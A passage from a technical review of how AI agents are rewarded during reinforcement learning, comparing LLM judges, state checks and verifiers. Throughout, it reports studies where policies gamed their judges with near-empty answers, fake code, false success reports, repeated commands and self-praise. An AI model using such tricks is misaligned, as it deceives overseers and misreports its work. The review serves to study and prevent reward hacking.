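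The third signal is needed to catch behavior that the judge may miss. If a stage requires repeated attempts to fix and test a program, an agent can run the same test several times without fixing anything, and the judge may accept that as effort. A rule against consecutive repetition catches this. Because $\gamma$ is never positive, an agent gains nothing by performing actions just to satisfy these rules.

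The formula also limits the judge's influence:

$$r = \alpha + w\beta, \qquad w = 0.5 \text{ if } \alpha = 1, \text{ otherwise } 0.2$$

Before any penalty, a step in a successful attempt earns at least 0.5 and a step in a failed attempt earns at most −0.8, so the judge cannot raise a failed attempt above a successful one. A step that breaks a rule gets −1, or its original reward if that is lower. The stage rewards apply only when none of the attempts at a task succeed or at least 75% do. Otherwise, the reward depends only on the outcome.

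A small weight limits a judge's influence only when something else in the group also varies, so it gives no protection when every attempt fails. All steps then earn either −0.8 or −1.2, apart from any penalties, and the stage reward alone determines which steps become more likely, as with Agent World Model's reward of 0.1.

To test the penalties, Wang, Friedland and colleagues repeated a 30-step training run without them. This model solved 49.4% of the tasks in a standard software benchmark, compared with 56.0% for the model trained with penalties. It also issued 67% more repeated commands than the untrained model, and it issued commands that only printed text. With the penalties, this behaviour almost disappeared. A policy can therefore learn to exploit a judge within 30 steps, even when tests determine the outcome reward. The penalties are a limited remedy because they cover only the tricks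 that the developers have listed.

### Sending an agent to look

All these checks need access to the environment's data. Developers often lack this access on a phone or a commercial website, and the final screenshot may not show what happened. In *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a second agent looks for the evidence after the first has finished.

Suppose the task was to take two photos. A language model called the reasoner writes a probing task, such as finding newly taken photos, and predicts that there should be two. An evaluator agent then opens the gallery to check. It summarises the original attempt and its own search as short claims, and the reasoner decides whether they agree. In the shop example, the evaluator would call `get_order(17)` after the agent had announced the refund, and the status "paid" would contradict the announcement.

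This approach assumes that inspecting the result of a task is easier than doing the task. Dai and colleagues tested this on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, where the same agent completed 67% of the probing tasks in about six steps and 54% of the original tasks in about 15. Across more than 3,000 trajectories from three benchmarks, ProRe's verdicts were right 93.7% of the time on average, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that only read the trajectory.

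When the researchers added simple probing, false positives fell from 7.7% to 2.6% of attempts, but false negatives rose from 3.4% to 7.9%. An evaluator that fails to find the photos can easily conclude that they don't exist. With better probing tasks, structured claims and repeated searches, both rates were 2.6%.

ProRe costs about six cents per attempt, roughly 34 times as much as Agent World Model's judge. Dai and colleagues used it to choose between repeated attempts and left reinforcement learning for later work, so they haven't shown how reliable it remains when a policy trains on its verdicts. The evaluator also receives only what the tools return, so an outdated reply or a field the agent filled in itself can lead to a wrong verdict.

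### One false report under three rules

The refund task shows how the different rules score a confident false report. The agent calls `refund_order(17, 600.00)`, receives an error and writes "refund issued". The state check gives $c = 0$ because the refunds table is empty. The judge's score $j$ is 0 if the judge detects the error and 1 if it accepts the agent's message as true.

| Rule | Reward if the judge notices | Reward if the judge believes the message |
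|---|---|---|
| Gating, $c \times j$ | 0 | 0 |
| Averaging, $(c + j)/2$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Free judgement, in which the judge sees $c$ and decides | 0 | 1 |

Only gating always gives the false report a reward of 0. Averaging halves its reward compared with free judgement, but the effect on its advantage depends on the other attempts. If two of eight attempts make the correct refund, five fail and earn 0, and one fools the judge with a false report, the false report gets an advantage of +0.44 under averaging and +1.29 under free judgement. Under gating it gets −0.58, like any other failure. If no attempt makes the refund, the false report gets +2.65 under both averaging and free judgement.

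Mixed designs can have the same weakness. In Wang, Su and colleagues' formula, the gate closes only after a forbidden change. A false report changes nothing, so the judge could still add up to 0.30. *SearchArt* (2026), which trains search agents, first compares the answer with a reference by fixed rules and uses a judge only when the rules are inconclusive. This works well for an answer in another language or with a different spelling of a name. In the refund example, it would send the false report to the judge, because a missing match doesn't count as a failure. Some developers of simulated environments anchor the judge's scores to code-based ones, as *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) does on part of its data.

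Gating has its own drawback when the tool is at fault. If the faulty tool returns "ok" for `refund_order(17, 60)` but saves nothing, the check gives $c = 0$ and a judge that approves of the call gives $j = 1$. A false report that the judge believes gives the same two numbers, so a formula that uses only these numbers can't reward the agent with the faulty tool without also rewarding the agent that made the false report. Free judgement can in principle separate them, because the trajectory with the false report contains an error message and the other contains "ok", but this depends on how carefully the judge reads.

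The choice therefore depends on which errors are more common. Wang and colleagues have reason to let the judge overrule the code because most of their environments contain at least one bug. But an agent could learn to exploit this by writing that the refund went through and the table may take a moment to update, which is the kind of temporary fault the judge has been told to expect. If developers test their tools first, a gate will wrongly reject fewer successful runs, because a correct call will rarely end in the wrong state.

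Even with a gate, an agent that has done the task can try to raise its score from the judge, for example by promising that the money will arrive within the hour. The judge can catch this only if it has the shop's policy.

Developers who run both a check and a judge can count the attempts that the judge accepts and the check rejects. If that number rises during training, either a tool is broken or the policy has learned to produce failed attempts that the judge accepts. Reading a few of the trajectories should show which.

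## Does training find the errors of an LLM judge?

Every LLM judge accepts some failed attempts. These errors harm training only if the policy makes such attempts often enough for GRPO to reinforce them. A fixed test measures only what a judge accepts. To learn whether a policy exploits the errors, researchers have to train one with the judge and compare the judge's scores with a better measure of success.

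### Near-empty answers that judges accept

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* began with a training run that collapsed. The policy was learning to answer reasoning questions, and Qwen2.5-72B rewarded each answer it judged equivalent to a reference answer. During the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had stopped solving the problems and wrote only phrases that normally introduce a solution, which the judge kept accepting.

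The researchers then tested other judges by submitting each of ten responses without content, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or an opening phrase, as the answer to questions from five datasets. Three datasets contain mathematics problems, from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition level (MATH and AIME), and two cover many subjects. The judges could see the correct answer, so every acceptance was a clear mistake.

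| Judge | Empty responses accepted, on average | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained to check answers | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B, the repaired judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

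These mistakes are hard to predict from how well a judge handles ordinary answers. On 500 normal responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, with a kappa of 0.88 against 0.90. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) But Qwen2.5-72B also accepted two thirds of the empty responses. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined good agreement with few false positives, while the larger ones had more false positives.

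Changing how the judge works gave mixed results. Prompting it to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4%. Leaving out the question, so that the judge only compared two answers, cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K but only from 62% to 50% on one of the general datasets. A judge of agents cannot use this remedy, because it needs the user's request.

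Retraining the judge worked much better. The researchers started with 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 examples labelled incorrect, each the first sentence of a new solution that GPT-4o-mini wrote to one of the original questions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples produced Master-RM-7B, whose agreement with human graders was 0.90. None of the ten test responses appeared among the new examples, so the judge had learned something more general than which specific phrases to reject. Even so, ten fixed responses test a judge less severely than a policy that writes hundreds of thousands of its own.

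### Exposure: what the policy writes and what the judge accepts

A fixed test does not measure how often the policy writes responses that the judge wrongly accepts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin of Columbia University point to an odd result in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. A policy in training did not exploit a small judge that failed many fixed tests, but it did exploit a more accurate judge fine-tuned from the first.

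Lyu and colleagues explain this by noting that GRPO can reinforce a pattern only when the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Suppose the policy writes $N$ responses per training step, a share $p$ of them follow some worthless pattern, and the judge accepts that pattern with probability FPR, its false-positive rate. The expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per step is then

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

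They predicted that a policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Each run used one of seven models as the judge, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. A program hidden from both the policy and the judge checked the answers. The researchers collected 14 kinds of worthless response from earlier work, including lone symbols, gibberish, instructions addressed to the grader and unsupported claims that the answer is right. Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted each kind.

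A small policy rarely writes the 14 patterns on its own, so the researchers seeded them. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three versions of the policy. The same judge therefore received each pattern at three different frequencies, which let the researchers separate the policy's influence from the judge's.

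There were 36 main runs of 300 steps each. Of these, 24 combined four judges with the three seeded policies and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Another nine tested three further judges on the hard problems, and three used an unseeded policy. At each step, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 32 problems, or 256 in all. The researchers measured the share of test responses that followed a pattern and passed the judge despite being wrong. They counted the pattern as exploited once this share had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

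The policy exploited its judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is how often the policy wrote the pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither measure.

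The false-positive rate alone still helped identify which patterns were exploited at all. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, it ranked a random exploited pattern above a random unexploited one 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure. A judge's overall accuracy did so only 38% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

### A worked example with 256 responses

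The clearest example is a set of six extra runs in which Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns at a time. The table shows two of them, both with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the judge.

| Run | Pattern | Responses per step | Accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | appeal to special expertise | 5.5 | 61% | 3.3 |
| First | claim that a proof exists, with no working | 1.5 | 90% | 1.4 |
| Second | claim that a proof exists, with no working | 3.6 | 90% | 3.2 |
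| Second | imitation of a system message | 4.8 | 30% | 1.4 |

In the first run, the policy wrote about 5.5 appeals to expertise in its 256 responses per step, and the judge accepted 61% of them, giving about 3.3 false rewards per step. The judge accepted claims of a proof at a higher rate, but the policy rarely wrote them, so it exploited appeals to expertise first. In the second run, claims of a proof were more common and the policy exploited them first, although it wrote imitation system messages more often. In all six runs, the pattern that the policy exploited first was the one with the highest exposure.

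Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation starts. In the main runs, a pattern took off after 234 to 804 rewarded responses, so doubling its exposure roughly halved the wait. For an exposure of 3.3, the predicted step was 82, with a range from 44 to 153, and the pattern took off at step 60.

Blocking a single loophole achieves little. In two repeated runs, the researchers added a rule rejecting the pattern the policy had exploited the first time. The policy exploited a different pattern, 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

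Exposure describes only the policy at the start of training, and the order of exploits can change later. Once most responses in a group use the same exploit, the group's average reward approaches the rate at which the judge accepts that exploit. A second pattern can then gain an advantage only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still produces it occasionally. In all six runs with a later exploit, that exploit had a higher false-positive rate than the first one.

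### Why hard problems matter

All 12 runs in which the policy exploited the judge used the hard problems, which it had solved only once or twice in eight tries before training. The policy exploited nothing in 12 runs on the easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, although some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4.

GRPO's formula explains the direction of this difference. Suppose the judge accepts $k$ of the eight responses to a problem and gives each a reward of 1. The mean reward is $q = k/8$. The squared distances from the mean add up to $8q(1-q)$. Lyu and colleagues' software divides this sum by 7 to get the variance, where dividing by 8 would give the slightly larger advantages quoted in earlier examples. An accepted response therefore has the advantage

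$$\hat{A} = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts only one of eight responses, $q$ is 1/8 and the advantage is $\sqrt{6.125}$, or about 2.47. If it accepts six, $q$ is 6/8 and the advantage is about 0.54. A lone false positive on a hard problem therefore pushes the policy more than four times as strongly as one among six accepted answers. In the experiment, the difference averaged about 2.6-fold.

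A rejected response is penalized more when more of the other responses in its group are accepted. Its advantage is −0.35 with one accepted response in the group and −1.62 with six. A pattern therefore has a positive average advantage only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other responses. If the judge accepts a pattern 63% of the time, the pattern's average advantage is about +1.0 on problems where the judge accepts 20% of all responses. On problems where the judge accepts 64%, the average is about zero, so training does not reinforce the pattern.

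The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole result. But the arithmetic applies to any group of binary rewards.

### What this experiment cannot settle

The three runs with an unseeded policy showed no exploitation, as expected from how rarely the original policy followed any of the 14 patterns. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses did. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, their exposure would have been less than 0.03, about 70 times below the lowest exposure at which the policy exploited a pattern in the main runs. However, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a collapse without mentioning any seeding, so a policy can find such a loophole by itself under other conditions.

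The experiment also used one small policy, one kind of mathematics problem and patterns that researchers already knew about. A larger policy might develop others. Lyu and colleagues did not train against one recent judge, Qwen3.8-27B, because it was too hard to fool. It accepted one of the seeded patterns on 1.5% of problems, another on 0.4% and the rest on none, and no pattern could reach an exposure of even 0.17.

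Another recent model, Qwen3.6-35B, accepted a lone symbol on 84.7% of problems but almost never accepted the other patterns. Its average false-positive rate over the 14 patterns would look respectable, but a policy can exploit the judge with a single pattern. xVerify, a half-billion-parameter judge built to check answers, accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and the policy did not exploit it in any of six runs.

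### Errors that a policy finds by itself

Judges that apply rubrics make subtler mistakes, which a policy can exploit with fairly normal answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, without planting any flaws. The judge, GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others, decided whether each answer met each rubric item. Three still stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers, but their grades were not used in training.

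Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the rubric items for which the policy had newly gained credit. The table shows how many of these credits were wrong according to all three reference models.

| Judge during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the policy increasingly learned to get credit it didn't deserve. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the scores GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters behaved similarly.

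GPT-4o-mini's errors were mundane. It gave credit for an item with two requirements when the answer met only one, read a claim into an answer that never made it, or accepted a related topic in place of the right one. In the shop, it might give full credit for "tells the customer the amount and the date of the refund" to a message that mentions only the amount. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but about one-seventh as often.

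Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied reward hacking by building a known flaw into the reward. They added a bonus to a normal judge's score whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format, good wishes or praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of four features on two datasets, one on following instructions and one on health.

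The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. In the health run with self-praise, the policy's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. The policy found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it early in training, because GRPO then reinforced the feature along with the good answers. In the other two runs, the feature was probably too rare in that kind of task for the policy to discover it in time. Both findings fit the idea of exposure, although a deliberate bonus may be easier to find than a natural flaw.

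Training scores rise whether or not the policy is exploiting the judge, so developers cannot detect this kind of exploitation from them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for it every 20 steps by having both the training judge and a stronger model from another family grade the policy on tasks outside the training set. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that reads the training log and compares early responses with later ones. The agent located the start of the exploitation to within 16 steps in five of six runs. Monitors that read the responses one step at a time missed the exploitation entirely in three of the six.

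### Agents that fooled their judges

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues at Meta, 2026) provides a direct example from agent training. It uses a simulated phone with twelve apps and 101 tools. A verifier takes every action that changes something and compares it with a list of required actions. Code checks exact values, such as which email the agent replied to. A language model decides whether free text, such as the content of the email, matches the required content.

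When Froger and colleagues used this verifier as a reward, the policy found a weakness in the verifier's language model. In search tasks, where the only required action is to send the user the answer, the policy learned to fill the message with increasingly complicated text that looked like program code but contained no answer. The language model failed to assess this text correctly and accepted the message. The researchers added a second language model check, which assesses the style of the text for any task, and report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking.

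The exploit needed no special access and worked through the only part of the action that code did not check. A verifier that is mostly code can therefore be as weak as its LLM judge on tasks where free text decides the outcome.

Froger and colleagues also compared their verifier with a judge that received all the actions and criteria in a single prompt. Both used Llama 3.3 70B and were tested on 450 hand-labelled trajectories.

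| Verifier | Agreement with the labels | Accepted attempts that were right | Successful attempts that it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge only | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Code checks plus LLM for free text | 98% | 99% | 95% |

These figures imply that the judge alone accepted about a third of all failed attempts, while the combined verifier accepted fewer than 1%. They show how many errors a policy could find at the start of training, but not how either rate would change after that.

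Training can also corrupt an environment that a language model simulates. *Qwen-AgentWorld* trained a model to predict what tools, terminals and apps would return, with an LLM judge scoring the predictions from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The model learned to raise its scores by adding statements that everything had gone well and by repeating key terms from the judge's instructions, neither of which made the simulation more accurate.

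If developers trained agents with such a simulator, the agents would receive its self-praise as tool results. A simulated refund tool that adds "completed successfully" to its replies because a judge once rewarded the phrase would mislead the agent and any judge that read the trajectory. The simulator's developers responded by making the judge compare predictable content exactly, showing it only the prediction, and combining its score with a reward computed by code. They do not report how much each measure contributed.

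A judge can mislead an optimiser even if the optimiser never changes a model's parameters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one language model rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. In one such system, a reviewer model looked for defects in legal documents, and a judge assessed its explanations. The rewriting model found terms that the judge favoured and instructed the reviewer to wrap every explanation in them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer was no better at finding defects.

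Wahi's report covers one developer's systems and mostly small test sets, and most pass rates come from a single run. Still, the jump is too large to be chance, and it shows that a judge's preferences can be found without GRPO. Any process that tries many variations and keeps the highest-scoring ones can find them.

*Gaming the Judge*, a paper from January 2026, reports that an agent's written reasoning can sway a judge even when the agent's actions stay the same.

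### False reports need no seeding

Policies trained on mathematics rarely write gibberish, but false claims of success made up about three quarters of some agents' failures in Advani's study. If agents make 256 attempts per step and half of them fail, that rate gives 96 false claims per step. A judge that catches 95% of these still rewards about five, so the exposure is roughly five. In the Columbia experiment, policies exploited patterns with an exposure of about two.

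That threshold may not apply to agents. A high exposure is harmless on tasks the agent often solves. If the judge accepts half of all attempts but only 5% of false claims, a false claim usually gets a negative advantage, so the agent learns to avoid it.

The effect reverses on tasks that no agent can solve. If `refund_order` rejects every full refund, all eight attempts fail. Suppose six end in a false claim and two report the problem honestly, and the judge catches five false claims but misses one. The missed one gets +2.47, and the other seven attempts get −0.35 each. On average, a false claim gets about +0.12 and an honest report gets −0.35, so training teaches the agent to hide failures even though the judge is right about seven of the eight attempts.

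Testing the tools first would remove many of these impossible tasks, so it would protect against the judge's errors as well as broken tools. A judge that gave partial credit for an honest report would also help. Developers can also use impossible tasks deliberately. Wahi plants test cases that no honest system can pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. In the shop, a task to refund an order that does not exist would serve the same purpose, because any attempt the judge accepted as a completed refund would be a false positive.

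### How much a stronger judge helps

Judges may improve faster than policies learn to exploit their errors. The best evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who changed only the judge and kept the policy, questions and other settings the same. The stronger judge gave about a seventh as many undeserved credits as the weaker one, and the share of undeserved credits did not grow during training. The policy's HealthBench score also kept rising until the end of training. This is much stronger evidence than the runs by Simonds and colleagues, which changed the task and the policy along with the judge.

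But "stronger" has to mean harder to fool, which is only loosely related to size, age or accuracy on normal answers. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted far more empty responses than the 7-billion-parameter one. In the Columbia experiment, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems. It exploited the model that judge came from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one of three. Training a judge on examples of worthless responses seems to matter more than making it bigger.

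Better instructions for the judge are a less reliable remedy. The most explicit prompt protected the small judge that Simonds and colleagues used for number puzzles. But Wahi spent six rounds trying to improve a judge of code quality, with less success. Four rounds of clearer definitions and stricter rules left its exact agreement with reference scores between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than at the start. Only making the judge write its reasons before its score helped, raising agreement to 51.9%.

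Even a judge that applies its rubric correctly can reward the wrong thing if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference models compare answers from the untrained model and from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. The reference models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without rubrics. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and under 9% on things it should avoid or get right.

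Rubrics for agents can easily have the same gap. A list of subgoals, like *EnvScaler*'s conditions for the refund task, can give full credit to an agent that also deletes order 18. SynthAgent's list of forbidden behaviours helps only with the harmful actions that someone anticipated.

There is less evidence for agents than for mathematics and written answers. *Gaia2* documents a policy that learned to fool the language model in its verifier during reinforcement learning. The agents of Wang, Friedland and colleagues, described earlier, learned within 30 steps to repeat commands that a judge could mistake for effort. However, SynthAgent trained with only an LLM judge on its tool tasks and still did much better on τ²-bench, which checks real database states. Exploitable errors therefore do not always ruin a training run, at least not within a couple of hundred steps. None of these experiments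 compared a weak and a strong judge on the same agent, so they do not show how far Mahmoud and colleagues' sevenfold improvement would carry over to agents that use tools.

A stronger judge would probably have noticed the meaningless code in *Gaia2*, since everything it needed was in the message. But a stronger judge would not help with a tool that silently fails to save the refund.

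## Do tested tools and state-based rewards train better agents?

Testing tools and checking the final state protect training from silent failures and persuasive text, but they don't guarantee a better agent, since a model can learn a lot from a reward that is sometimes wrong. To measure the benefit, researchers have to train copies of the same model that differ only in the tools or the verifier, then test them on unfamiliar tasks. Tu and colleagues varied both the tools and the verifier for ScaleEnv, and Wang and colleagues compared three verifiers in Agent World Model.

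### ScaleEnv with one part left out

Tu and colleagues trained three separate agents from Qwen3-8B: one with their full method, one with an LLM judge in place of the state check, and one in environments whose tools and tasks they had never run. Each agent attempted every task in τ²-bench four times. The table shows the average success rates in percent, but Tu and colleagues published only the overall average for the agent trained with the judge.

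| Training of Qwen3-8B | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 30.5 | 21.5 | 30.1 |
| Without execution checks | 42.3 | 30.0 | 25.2 | 32.5 |
| With an LLM judge | | | | 36.5 |
| Full method | 50.9 | 37.5 | 27.2 | 38.5 |

The full method added 8.4 points. Training with the judge instead reduced that gain by 2 points, leaving about three quarters of it, and training without the execution checks reduced it by 6, leaving less than a third.

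The 6 points reflect more than the value of unit tests. In that run, Tu and colleagues also left out the step that repairs each task's starting data until the task is solvable, so an agent might have to refund an order that didn't exist. The rewards may also have become less accurate, because ScaleEnv normally obtains the ground-truth state by running the known solution. The result is a good reason to run everything before training, but it doesn't separate the effects of correct tools, solvable tasks and accurate rewards.

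Experiments with generated websites gave similar results. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of the unverified tasks could be completed within a set number of steps. Agents learned poorly on these tasks because many attempts failed through no fault of the agent. Verified environments improved learning even when the reward came only at the end of a task. Adding state-based rewards for intermediate progress helped most in verified environments and only a little in unverified ones.

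Tu and colleagues attribute the judge's 2-point disadvantage to reward hacking, but they didn't measure reward hacking. The judge might instead have made random mistakes, which slow learning without teaching the agent to deceive. They could have found out with little extra effort by running each task's state check alongside the judge without using its result in the reward.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) provides slightly more evidence of hacking, because it includes a response that fooled the judge. During training, the model had to predict how its environment would respond, and the judge gave high scores to predictions that showed no real understanding. In a control run where the reward depended only on whether the output was well formed, Qwen3-8B's score on τ²-bench rose by 0.3 points, compared with 6.9 for the real reward. A similar control in ScaleEnv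 would show how much of the 6.4-point gain under the judge depended on the judge's verdicts.

The 2 points could also be chance. Tu and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars. τ²-bench has 278 tasks, each attempted four times, so chance in the test alone gives the difference between two agents a standard error of up to 2.2 points. Training adds more randomness. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated three of their training runs for agents that operate a computer, and the results had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If ScaleEnv's runs vary as much, the difference between two runs with the same setup would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Chance could then easily produce a gap of 2 points, but would be fairly unlikely to produce a gap of 6.

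The test may also favour the state check, because τ²-bench scores agents mainly by comparing databases. An agent trained with a judge might explain a refund better and get no credit for it. Both comparisons used only the 8B model. The full method raised the 32B model's average by just 2.6 points, so leaving out a part could have quite a different effect on that model.

### Three verifiers in Agent World Model

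Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with an LLM judge alone, with code alone, and with a judge that reads the results of the code. They tested the agents on τ²-bench, on BFCLv3, which tests how well a model calls functions, and on MCP-Universe, which uses real services such as maps and financial data. The table also includes the untrained models.

| Size | Verifier | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench, one attempt | τ²-bench, best of four | MCP-Universe |
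|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | untrained | 54.92 | 15.83 | 34.89 | 6.15 |
| | LLM only | 51.92 | 15.65 | 35.97 | 6.70 |
| | code only | 55.66 | 14.93 | 32.01 | 6.15 |
| | code-augmented | 64.50 | 22.57 | 43.89 | 6.70 |
| 8B | untrained | 53.83 | 26.44 | 50.72 | 6.70 |
| | LLM only | 55.46 | 26.44 | 52.52 | 10.62 |
| | code only | 60.00 | 29.59 | 52.88 | 5.59 |
| | code-augmented | 65.94 | 33.45 | 55.40 | 11.17 |
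| 14B | untrained | 61.25 | 36.69 | 55.40 | 8.38 |
| | LLM only | 65.44 | 31.03 | 55.76 | 10.62 |
| | code only | 65.04 | 29.50 | 53.60 | 8.38 |
| | code-augmented | 70.18 | 39.03 | 57.19 | 12.29 |

The code-augmented judge came first in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied for first in the other. It was the only verifier for which the trained model beat the untrained one every time. For the 14B model, training with either of the other two verifiers lowered the single-attempt score on τ²-bench by more than 5 points.

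Wang and colleagues' results don't support their ranking of LLM-only judging as the weakest verifier and code-only verification as an improvement on it. LLM-only judging beat code-only verification in 8 of the 12 comparisons, including all four at 14B. On average across the three model sizes, code-only verification led by 2.6 points on BFCLv3, LLM-only judging led by 2.6 points on MCP-Universe, and the two were close on τ²-bench.

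The 12 comparisons are also not fully independent, because they come from only nine training runs. Wang and colleagues report no repeats or error bars. MCP-Universe has 179 tasks in this evaluation, so the code-augmented judge's lead over LLM-only judging at 8B is a single task. Its leads on BFCLv3 and in single attempts on τ²-bench are more convincing, at 3.9 to 8.8 points over the next-best verifier.

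Part of that lead may come from partial credit rather than from combining evidence. The code-only verifier gave 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, while the code-augmented judge could also give 0.1 for partial progress. In Wang and colleagues' training logs, each model failed every attempt at 24% to 28% of its tasks. On those tasks, only partial credit can distinguish the attempts that came closer. A fairer test would also let the code give partial credit, as *EnvScaler* does.

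Length of training may matter too. The LLM judge compared most favorably with code-based rewards on the 14B model, which trained for only 32 steps, while the smaller models trained for up to 96. The 14B model therefore had less time to learn to exploit the judge's errors.

ScaleEnv's state check, used with tools that had passed unit tests, slightly outperformed a judge, while Agent World Model's code-only verifier, used with less thoroughly tested tools, did no better than a judge. The results may differ because state checks depend on sound tools, but the systems differ in so many other ways that this remains a guess.

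Wang and colleagues also trained the same models on the same tasks with GPT-5 simulating the tool results. There was no database to inspect, so a language model presumably decided the reward too. These agents did about as well as those trained with code-run tools and an LLM-only judge, scoring higher in five comparisons, lower in six and the same in one. Running tools as code therefore seems to have helped largely by giving the verifier evidence.

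### A judge that beat the rules

Wan and colleagues' result favours judges. They trained agents to operate a computer in OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks with coded rules that check the outcome. They started from two models and trained separate policies for browser, presentation and operating-system tasks. The reward came either from the rules or from one of three judges. The same rules then scored every policy on tasks it had not trained on. The table shows average success rates in percent.

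| Starting model | Rules | CUAJudge | OS-Themis | SeekJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 22.9 | 24.5 | 22.5 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.2 | 25.1 | 25.6 | 31.6 |

Training with SeekJudge, the paper's own judge, beat training with the rules by 3.3 points on average, or about 2.9 standard errors. Training with the other two judges did worse than training with the rules on average.

On the training tasks, the order was reversed. Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 56% of the time when trained with the rules and 49% when trained with SeekJudge. The policies trained with the rules had learned to satisfy them on familiar tasks, but that skill carried over less well to unfamiliar ones. Each kind of task had only 12 to 24 training examples, so this could be ordinary overfitting.

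SeekJudge also gives a finer reward than pass or fail, adding the average score of the individual steps to a score for the whole trajectory. Its advantage may therefore come more from graded rewards than from better verdicts, as with the partial credit in Agent World Model. Wan and colleagues trained this judge on trajectories from more than 10,000 tasks, which most developers who prompt a general model have not done. Their result shows that a specialised judge can train better agents than code does, but it gives no reason to expect the same from judges in general.

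### Scores from different papers

Comparing the published results on τ²-bench is not enough to settle the question. Four systems have trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on this benchmark. The table gives the unweighted average over its three domains.

| System | What decides the reward | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleEnv | state check | 30.1 | 38.5 |
| Agent World Model | code-augmented judge | 26.5 | 34.4 |
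| *EnvScaler*, tested by Wang and colleagues | state checks | 26.5 | 37.9 |
| SynthAgent | LLM judge | 18.8 | 43.3 |

SynthAgent, which relies on an LLM judge and simulated tools, has both the highest score and the largest gain. But the scores before training differ by more than 11 points, although the model has the same name in every row. These differences must come largely from how each team ran the test, for example from the prompt or the model that played the customer, and they are larger than most of the effects that researchers want to measure.

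The results also depend on the benchmark. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the *EnvScaler* agent beat their own on τ²-bench but scored only 36.8 on BFCLv3, 17 points below the untrained model. They suspect that the existing tasks from which *EnvScaler* builds its environments overlap with τ²-bench. *EnvScaler* also trains the model to imitate examples before reinforcement learning, so the verifier is only one of many differences between the two methods.

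### Agreement with human verdicts

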